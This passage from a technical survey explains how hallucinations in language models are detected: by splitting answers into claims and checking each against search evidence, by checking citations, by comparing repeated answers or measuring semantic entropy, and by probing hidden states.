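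The source can also be wrong, as was the document that placed the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town. Every method in this section should accept a summary that copies such an error and flag one that silently corrects it. Chen and colleagues assume that the source is accurate, which is reasonable for a chosen set of documents but less so for passages from a web search. Finding an error in the source requires evidence from elsewhere.

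## How are claims checked when no source is supplied?

When someone asks a chatbot for a biography, they supply no document to check the answer against, so the detector has to find its own evidence, usually in Wikipedia or through a web search. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) formally sets out the core sequence: split the text into claims, search for evidence on each, give each a verdict, and combine the verdicts. Before searching, many systems also rewrite claims that make no sense on their own and drop those that no source could confirm.

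### One biography, three scores

Suppose a model answers, "Marta Lind is a Swedish chemist born in Uppsala in 1958. She won the Nobel Prize for her beautiful work on batteries." The search finds one relevant page, an encyclopaedia entry about a Swedish chemist of that name who was born in Uppsala in 1956 and worked on batteries. The entry does not mention a Nobel Prize.

| Claim | Encyclopaedia entry | Verdict |
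|---|---|---|
| Marta Lind is Swedish | agrees | supported |
| Marta Lind is a chemist | agrees | supported |
| Marta Lind was born in Uppsala | agrees | supported |
| Marta Lind was born in 1958 | gives 1956 | unsupported |
| Marta Lind won the Nobel Prize | no mention | unsupported |
| Marta Lind worked on batteries | agrees | supported |
| Marta Lind's work is beautiful | not searched | dropped as opinion |

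Replacing "she" with "Marta Lind" matters because a search for "She won the Nobel Prize" would return pages about other people. The entry supports four of the six checkable claims, so the answer scores 0.67.

Another splitter might produce only three claims: that Lind is a Swedish chemist, that she was born in Uppsala in 1958, and that she won the Nobel Prize for her work on batteries. Only the first has full support, so the score drops to 0.33. A third splitter might add "Marta Lind is a person" and "Marta Lind is a scientist" to the original six, which raises the score to 6/8, or 0.75. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn against treating claim-level scores from different splitting rules as interchangeable.

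A detector can instead flag the whole answer if any claim fails. This rule would flag this answer under all three splits, but finer splitting gives the rule more chances to reject a correct text. *DecMetrics* (2025) attributes a slight loss of accuracy to these extra chances, because some of the added claims are inessential and hard to verify.

### FActScore

This approach to long answers began with Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They define the score of an answer y as

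f(y) = (number of facts in y that the knowledge source supports) / (number of facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count. The definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. Under the last assumption, inventing a Nobel Prize lowers the score of Lind's biography no more than getting her birth year wrong.

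Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every fact. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. When two freelancers checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on the system. Checking cost $4 per biography, since each contained 26 to 41 facts on average. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

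To reduce the cost, Min and colleagues had a language model judge each fact with relevant Wikipedia passages in its prompt. With ChatGPT as the judge, InstructGPT's estimated score was 47.6%, close to the true score of 42.5%. When ChatGPT judged from its own knowledge, the estimate was 82.1%.

An accurate average can hide many wrong verdicts, because wrongly accepted facts and wrongly rejected ones cancel out. A smaller judge based on Llama, combined with a second method that scores how likely each word is, estimated InstructGPT's score to within 1.4 points. ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, but its average was further off because most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support. The judge that ranks generators best can therefore be worse at finding the false sentence in an answer.

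### SAFE and VeriScore

SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search to check other kinds of text. It also added steps to rewrite vague claims and remove irrelevant ones. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the snippets that come back, and writes another query. After five rounds, the model gives a verdict.

SAFE's score also penalises answers that avoid errors by containing very little. If an answer has |C| claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

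P = S / |C|, R = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

In F1@K, K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. With K = 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, and scores 0.40. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 24 has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, and scores 0.82. The second answer contains six unsupported claims but scores about twice as high as the first, which contains none. F1@K can be sensible for comparing generators, but it is a poor measure of whether a particular answer contains hallucinated content.

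*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE splits text too finely. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a description of Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, the first being "Longwood House is a place". It also extracted opinions and personal anecdotes. Processing 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4 took 35 minutes.

VeriScore, the system built by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims about an event or state that a reliable source could confirm. It also reads the surrounding sentences, so it can replace "she" with a name as it extracts each claim. Three annotators preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the annotators were choosing the list with the least uncheckable content and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

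VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and compares it with up to ten results. To see whether people can do this reliably, Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against their search results. Three annotators each judged the same 50 claims and all agreed on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. Overall, the results supported 55% of claims, contradicted 2.8% and left 42% undecided.

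VeriScore then merges the last two groups into "unsupported". Annotators judged 135 of the 144 claims in that merged group to be undecided and nine to be contradicted. A low VeriScore may therefore mean that the search found too little evidence, not that the answer is false.

Running VeriScore on 400 GPT-4o answers with prompted commercial models cost $1,038, about $2.60 per answer, so Song and colleagues also trained open models to do the scoring. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5, but sets K to the median number of supported claims across answers. Song and colleagues used the median number of extracted claims, so the two versions can give the same answer different scores.

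### Fewer searches and less splitting

The main complaint about these systems was that they were slow. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) counted about 60 model and search calls for a typical answer, which took about 100 seconds. Each of the answer's 14 sentences needed one call to extract its claims, and each of the 23 claims needed a search and a verdict. Their replacement searches once per sentence, then uses one trained model to extract and judge all the claims in a single call, and is 6.6 times faster.

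VeriFastScore's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 when averaged for each generator. The two match less well on individual claims, where VeriFastScore gives 66% of VeriScore's claims the same verdict and 17.6% a different one, and misses 15%. Because VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's output, these figures measure how well it copies VeriScore, including any mistakes VeriScore makes.

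*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of searches further. Its model groups claims about the same person or event, runs a search only when a group contains a low-confidence claim, and uses the results for the whole group. For Lind, one search could settle all six claims. EAVer makes about three searches per answer, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE.

Language models rarely misstate a text when they split it into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original and 13 that could not be understood alone. Deciding how finely to split is harder. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that splitting does not consistently help, because the result varies with the length of the text and the strength of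 the model giving the verdicts. The choice of evidence also matters. For medical answers, *MedScore* (2025) reports that changing the verification method greatly changes the score.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complicated sentences. It draws a graph of the people, places and other things in a sentence, linking any two that the sentence relates. If every item can be reached from every other in at most three links, the system checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it checks each link separately, and searches again when it cannot settle one. Across five language models and three test sets, it had the best average result of the systems compared.

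### Judges with and without a search engine

The alternative that uses the fewest resources is to ask an LLM judge whether an answer is true, using only what it learned in training. Zheng and colleagues compared such judges with search-based systems on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. The macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The search counts are averages over this test set and another.

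| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, own knowledge | 0 | 89.7% | 0.543 |
| GPT-4.1, own knowledge | 0 | 61.5% | 0.707 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, own knowledge | 0 | 42.1% | 0.722 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 0.621 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 0.609 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 0.646 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 0.650 |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 35.9% | 0.741 |

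Judge models that rely on their own knowledge accept too many claims. Even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of the unsupported ones, and a judge that has learned the same falsehood as the generator is unlikely to flag it. Training and a search engine reduced Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from nearly 90% to 36%.

Surprisingly, Opus 4.8 without search had a higher macro-F1 than four search-based systems. The scoring may be part of the reason, because Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict only if the system's claim closely matched the wording of one of the annotators' claims. FActScore's claims seldom did, so its result covers a smaller and perhaps unusual selection of claims. The comparison still suggests that a search engine adds little if the rest of the system is weak.

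A judge can also work from a reference. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked 29 models for his own biography and listed every false statement in the results, such as a birth year of 1978 instead of 1981. He then gave five judges the list and asked which of its errors each biography contained. The F1 was 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. This task is much easier than checking facts, because the judge only has to match statements in the biography with those on the list. A judge using the list would miss any error not on it, and the test could not measure this weakness because the list came from the same biographies.

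### Errors in ChatGPT conversations

Developers use LLM judges to estimate how often their products are wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims made by GPT-5-thinking, released in August 2025, were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim was 4.8% for GPT-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. OpenAI also counted correct claims per response, which is useful because a model could reduce its error rate by claiming less. GPT-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims as o3 (7.2 versus 7.7), so this does not explain most of its improvement.

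Such figures are hard to compare between releases. The news site AIgazine reports results from OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.2, which used a grading model with web access on prompts meant to resemble real conversations. In those results, 1.1% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, a quarter of the earlier figure, but 7.3% of its responses had a major error, 1.5 times the earlier figure. The prompts, the grader or the way of counting claims had probably changed. Comparisons within one release are safer, and in the GPT-5.2 card, GPT-5.2-thinking did better than GPT-5-thinking on both measures, at 0.8% and 5.8%.

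### Invented citations

A citation is easier to check than most claims, because a search can usually establish whether the cited work exists. *HalluHard* tests both whether the work exists and whether it supports the claim. Models are instructed to cite a source for each factual statement about law, research or medicine. A claim counts as hallucinated if its citation is wrong or if the cited work does not fully support it. One model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as evidence that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to that paper, the answers must not change over time.

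Search engine snippets are often enough to confirm that a paper exists, but they seldom show details from deep within it, so the benchmark's judge opens the sources. It searches for up to five rounds, typically opening up to two web pages and one PDF in each, and stops early if it has enough evidence. It then selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total, and judges the citation and the content separately. If it cannot decide, a language model with its own web search takes over.

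Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking around 120 claims from ten responses about research. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and how often each judge agreed with their consensus.

| Comparison | Does the cited work exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
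| *HalluHard*'s judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |

Automatic judges are about as reliable as people at deciding whether a work exists, but somewhat less reliable at deciding what it supports. The gap between SAFE and *HalluHard*'s judge on support is only about seven claims, but the reason is clear in about half of the cases that SAFE alone got wrong. In one, SAFE rejected a correct statement about a physics review because the snippets gave only a general description, while *HalluHard*'s judge found the passage in the full text.

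*HalluHard*'s judge also makes mistakes, often because it is too strict. It rejected a citation to a real 1992 article because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a fair paraphrase of a book on learning because the example questions in the claim were not in the book. The two students disagreed with each other over similar cases, so some of these mistakes arise because "supports" is vague.

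Giving a model web search greatly reduces wrong citations, but its effect on unsupported content varies. The table, calculated from the benchmark's published rates, divides all claims about research into three groups.

| Model | Citation missing or wrong | Real work, claim unsupported | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
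| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With search, wrong citations fell by more than three-quarters for both models. The share of claims that misreport a real work halved for Opus but hardly changed for GPT-5.2. That share understates GPT-5.2's improvement, because search also gave it many more real citations. Among claims with a real citation, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

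One likely reason for the remaining errors is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopaedic pages that it could read. A detector that only checks whether cited works exist would wrongly pass nearly half of the claims GPT-5.2 made with search, because the cited works exist but do not support them.

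### Missing evidence, bad pages and false combinations

When a search finds no support for a claim, the claim may be false, it may be true but obscure, or the query may have been poor. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test in which six language models answered news questions using web search. The models were weakest at finding the relevant reports. A detector that depends on the same kind of search should have similar trouble.

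A claim's absence from Wikipedia is stronger evidence against some claims than others. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that seven were absent from the Wikipedia page where they would be expected. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her page nor the film's mentions this, which is fairly good evidence against it. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, which his page could easily leave out even if it were true. FActScore labels both claims unsupported. Three more of the 30 were annotators' mistakes, typically because the information was on a page about something else.

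The evidence can also be wrong. Wikipedia's text credited the producer Sajid Nadiadwala with "various" debut director awards for the film *Kick*, although a table on the site listed only one. A detector that found only the text would accept the false claim that he won several.

An outdated page can cause the opposite error. VeriScore accepts a claim only if no result contradicts any part of it, so a single page from 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host would make it reject the correct answer, Paris. Song and colleagues found such conflicts for only seven of the 320 claims in their sample, but conflicts should be more frequent for facts that change. Checking the dates of the pages would help.

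Splitting a sentence into separate claims can hide an error that better evidence would not reveal, because every claim can be true while the sentence is false. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a 1968 karate victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search could confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing any connection between them. Similarly, if Marta Lind had won her Nobel Prize for work on enzymes, the claims "Marta Lind won the Nobel Prize" and "Marta Lind worked on batteries" would both pass, although the original sentence linking them would be false.

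*The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a partial remedy that checks each small fact again with the full claim as context. ElementCheck also keeps the whole sentence available when it checks the parts. With either method, the judge can take into account the word "for" in Lind's biography, but the search still has to find a page that states what the prize was for.

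## What does disagreement between repeated answers reveal?

Searching for evidence is slow, and sometimes there is none to find. A detector can instead ask the generator the same question several times and compare the answers. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, at least two had to be wrong.

Detectors of this kind assume that a model's answers agree when it has learned a fact and vary when it hasn't. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "consistency hypothesis". *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why it should hold by comparing the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Training text mentions Messi so often that the model should give "footballer" a high probability. For John Smith, the probability is spread over many professions, so repeated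 samples will name different ones.

A model's repeated answers to a question tend to differ more in meaning when it gets the question wrong. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, had a 30-billion-parameter model answer each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times. The ten answers had 1.9 different meanings on average when the model got the question right, and 3.9 when it got it wrong. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and then comparing its answers doesn't reveal the error.

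### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT checks a passage one sentence at a time. The generator writes the passage, then responds to the same prompt 20 more times with random sampling. The detector measures how much each sentence disagrees with each sample, and in most versions averages the results.

Suppose a sentence says Marta Lind was born in 1958, and five samples give 1956, 1958, 1961, 1956 and no year at all. In the most accurate version, an LLM reads each sample and decides whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average, here 0.8. The sample that omits the year counts against the sentence as much as one that contradicts it, so a true detail that the model seldom mentions can look invented.

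Another version replaces the LLM with a small entailment model and uses only its scores for contradiction (z_c) and support (z_e):

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

This drops the "neutral" verdict, which is the right one for a sample that gives no year. The result for such a sample then depends on which of the other two verdicts the model assigns a higher probability, although neither is correct.

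The other three versions are simpler. One generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and compares the answers based on the passage with those based on the samples. Another measures each sentence's similarity to the closest sentence in each sample. The last counts how often words appear in the samples and scores a sentence by its rarest word, so "1958" would look suspicious if it hardly ever appeared there. *SelfCheck-Eval* refines this method by combining the counts of words with nearly the same meaning, so that a synonym isn't mistaken for made-up content.

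For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences seriously wrong, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. The first two columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about the same as the proportion of sentences that are of the type being detected. The last column gives the correlation with human scores for whole passages.

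| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.270 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 0.832 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| Similar sentences | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.582 |
| Questions and answers | 0.843 | 0.481 | 0.611 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.647 |
| Entailment model | 0.925 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| Prompted LLM | 0.934 | 0.671 | 0.783 |

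The 0.934 is less impressive than it looks, because 73% of the sentences were false. Some passages were also entirely invented, which probably made them easy to catch. When Manakul and colleagues excluded those passages and looked only for seriously wrong sentences, the best version scored 0.532, against 0.297 for guessing.

Agreement between samples is a fairly good substitute for evidence, but actual evidence works better. When the prompted LLM was given the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, the score for serious errors rose from 0.532 to 0.653 and the correlation from 0.783 to 0.859.

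### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

The detector first samples several answers, usually ten. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing, using an entailment model. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The entailment model reads each answer together with the question, since "Paris" alone does not entail "The capital of France is Paris". If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

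H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Suppose that seven of ten answers say Marta Lind was born in 1956, two say 1958 and one says 1961. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats,

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If all ten answers are 1956, they form one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, H = 0. Ten different years would give H = ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest value possible with ten answers.

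Without the grouping step, entropy would count differences in wording as uncertainty. A model might give the same answer in ten different wordings, such as "1956", "She was born in 1956" and "Lind's birth year was 1956". Entropy over the exact strings would be 2.30, the same as for ten different years. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings.

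The calculation for Lind counts answers, so it needs only their text. If token probabilities are available, p_c can instead be the total probability of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the groups sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

The score applies to the question, not to any particular answer. It is 0.80 whether the user sees "1956" or "1958", although "1956" is more common in the samples. SelfCheckGPT would score the two answers differently.

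### What the *Nature* tests found

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school maths problems. They withheld the passages that some datasets supply because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. In one example, semantic entropy correctly flagged Llama 2's answers about the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. The answers variously described it as regulating cell growth, the cell's skeleton and genetic recombination.

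The paper claims to detect only "confabulations", which it defines as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The definition excludes misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward and systematic reasoning errors. Since the tests counted every wrong answer, the score of 0.790 probably understates how well the method finds confabulations. The method can score lower on a dataset with many consistent errors. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured only 0.58, using five samples.

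### Signals that need one answer

The simplest signal that needs no sampling is sequence probability, usually the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, as in translation. This relies on doubt about a fact lowering the probability of the words that state it. It works best for one-word answers, because in a full sentence the model also divides its probability between different phrasings. The probabilities should also come from the model that generated the answer. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's passages with LLaMA's probabilities instead of GPT-3's own, the correlation with human judgements fell from 0.57 to 0.22.

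P(True), which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to the token "True" as the score. This assumes that a model can detect errors in an answer it has just written. The method works better when the prompt also includes other sampled answers, but generating them takes extra computation. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), it also needs several worked examples in the prompt to work well. Farquhar and colleagues supplied up to 20, along with sampled answers, and P(True) still scored only 0.698 in their tests.

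The third option is to ask the model how confident it is and use the number it writes. This works with any chatbot, but nothing in how a model generates text guarantees that the number reflects how accurate the answer is likely to be.

In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues compared these signals on newer models. The table gives AUROC averaged over their question-answering datasets. Self-evaluation here means the basic form of P(True), in which the model judges a single answer.

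| Signal | Extra answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0 | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Sequence probability | 0 | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0 | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 5 | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

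Semantic entropy performs worse than both sequence probability and self-evaluation on all four models, which is very different from the *Nature* result. Li and colleagues took five samples instead of ten, and their average includes multiple-choice questions, which produce few paraphrases to group. Either difference could explain part of the gap. Even so, these results cast doubt on whether sampling is worth the extra computation.

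*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) explains why no single signal catches every error. When a model gives a different answer each time but assigns high probability to the words of each one, comparing samples catches the problem and token probability misses it. Only token probability can flag an answer that the model repeats every time with low probability. On GPT-4o's trivia answers, the best consistency measure had an AUROC of 0.653 and the best probability measure 0.675, compared with 0.810 and 0.791 for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Chauhan attributes the drop to larger models making more of their errors confidently and repeatedly.

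P(True) can even perform worse than chance. In the same study, its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.675 on trivia but 0.331 on questions that have no answer, where it tended to rate fabrications above appropriate refusals.

### Reducing the number of samples

Generating ten extra answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one. The prompted version of SelfCheckGPT needs even more, because checking a passage of eight sentences against 20 samples takes 160 further LLM calls. Using four samples reduces this to 32 calls, and lowered the correlation with human scores only from 0.783 to 0.765. Grouping answers for semantic entropy takes much less compute. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and Kuhn and colleagues note that their entailment model makes each comparison in less time than the main model takes to generate a token.

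Taking fewer samples makes semantic entropy unreliable. A model that answers "1956" 80% of the time will give that answer three times in a row about half the time, and counting those answers gives an entropy of 0. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, instead estimate a range of plausible entropies. They also use the probability the model gave each sampled answer as a minimum for the probability of its meaning, which makes even a single sample informative. If the model gave "1956" a probability of 0.9, the entropy is probably low, whereas a probability of 0.05 leaves most of the probability unaccounted for.

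One method keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so easy questions get fewer samples. It matched the original method's AUROC with 59% of the samples.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only two answers. The model first gives its most likely answer, then answers again. Whenever the next word would make the second answer too similar to the first, the program rejects that word and tries the next most likely one. If the model has learned the answer, it should be hard to divert. When asked for the capital of France and blocked from saying "Paris", Llama 2 produced other forms of the same answer, including "Par-ee". When asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it switched from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections.

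A small classifier turns six measurements of this resistance, such as the number of rejected tokens and their probabilities, into a score. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.747 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.785 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.721. The typical question took 3.6 times as many tokens as the first answer alone, instead of ten times.

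The comparison somewhat favours diversion decoding, because its classifier was trained on 1,300 labelled questions from the same dataset, while semantic entropy used no labels. Diversion decoding also needs token probabilities, and Abdeen and colleagues tested it only on short factual answers.

Other variants change what the detector measures. *Semantic Energy* (2025) replaces the probabilities with the network's raw scores, so the result can still vary when every sample agrees. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) compares six measures, including CoCoA, which combines the main answer's probability with how much the samples differ from it. CoCoA therefore scores the answer that the user sees.

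### Temperature and grouping mistakes

The amount of disagreement depends partly on a setting called temperature, T. Before drawing a token, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives three birth years probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, each as a single token. At T = 1 the entropy is 0.80. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to 0.35, although the model is the same. A threshold chosen at one temperature may therefore be useless at another.

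Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on trivia questions with a sampling temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures produced too little variety, and higher ones produced less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to details like this. They also excluded the least likely tokens from sampling, which may have made temperature matter less.

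The entailment model makes mistakes too. When Kuhn and colleagues checked its groupings against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was correct for 92.7% of the trivia answers and 95.5% of the answers to questions about a passage. One mistake can matter a lot, because wrongly separating one of ten equivalent answers from the rest raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33.

Sometimes the entailment model is right but the grouping rule is too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered correctly, sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the detector put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which one-way entailment is enough if neither answer contradicts the other. That rule would group the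 BSkyB answers together, but it could also group answers that contradict each other. For example, "In the 1950s" is compatible with both 1956 and 1958, so if it comes first, both could join its group.

### Long answers with many claims

Two accurate biographies of the same person can have little in common if one describes her family and the other her career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into claims and test each one. For each claim, an LLM writes six questions that the claim might answer. The generator answers each question three times, and the detector computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy over the six questions.

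They tested this method on biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. It detected false claims better than both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Checking a biography of around 440 characters took nearly 130 extra answers, 18 for each of about seven claims.

Most of the errors came from the step of writing the questions. For the claim that Marta Lind was born in Uppsala, "Where was Lind born?" is a good question. "What is Lind's connection with Uppsala?" is worse because it could get several different true answers, and their differences could make a correct claim look doubtful.

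SelfCheckGPT compares sentences with whole samples, so it doesn't need to write questions, but a sentence can mix true and false claims. Chauhan suggests counting how many samples contain each claim, and notes that matching claims across reworded and reordered samples is still an open problem.

### Questions with several right answers

Repeated answers can disagree even when they are all correct. If a user asks for the name of a French river, "the Loire" and "the Rhône" are both correct, but they form two groups. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that such questions raise the uncertainty scores of correct answers, which makes those answers harder to tell from wrong ones. Detectors worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty.

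An ambiguous question can have the opposite effect, producing a low disagreement score even though the user may have meant something other than what the model answered. Staliūnaitė and colleagues take an example from AmbigQA: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers. A model might alternate between them, but *Why Don't You Know?* found that models tend to pick one reading with apparent confidence and almost never ask for clarification.

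Disagreement between repeated answers is a poor guide to errors when the question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy, a measure of this disagreement, on unambiguous questions but changed little on ambiguous ones. They cite Tomov and colleagues, who found that such measures do little better than chance on ambiguous datasets. The problem also affects ordinary benchmarks, since about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, the trivia set used in many of these tests, are ambiguous.

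One approach trains separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, then weights the two by the estimated probability that a question is ambiguous. On standard datasets, this raised some measures' scores for picking out answers to reject by more than ten points. Ambiguity is itself difficult to estimate, and semantic entropy hardly helps. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54, while a classifier reading Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states reached 0.73.

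## What do a model's internal activations reveal?

A classifier that uses hidden states recognised ambiguous questions better than semantic entropy did. Similar classifiers, called probes, can look for errors directly. A probe needs only one answer and uses vectors that the generator has already computed, so running it adds almost no computation. But it is a white-box detector, so it needs access to the generator's internal states, which most commercial chatbots don't provide.

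### Building a probe

Researchers first collect answers from a model, usually thousands, and label each one correct or hallucinated. They run the model over each question and answer and save the hidden state h of one token at one layer. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, h is a list of 4,096 numbers. They then fit a logistic classifier:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The classifier multiplies each number in h by its weight in w, then adds the results and a constant b. The function σ turns the total into a probability of hallucination, p. Suppose h had only two numbers, (2, −1), with weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

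A detector's accuracy depends on which layer it reads, because early layers mostly represent individual words and the last ones prepare the next token. The best layer is usually in the middle or later, and researchers find it by testing several on held-out data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.741 at 20% of the network's depth and 0.898 at 85%.

What a probe can detect also depends on which token it reads. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), most earlier work used the last token of the answer, because attention gives that token access to everything before it. A probe on the last token of the question can predict an error before the model writes anything, but it gives the same score to every answer that might follow.

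### SAPLMA

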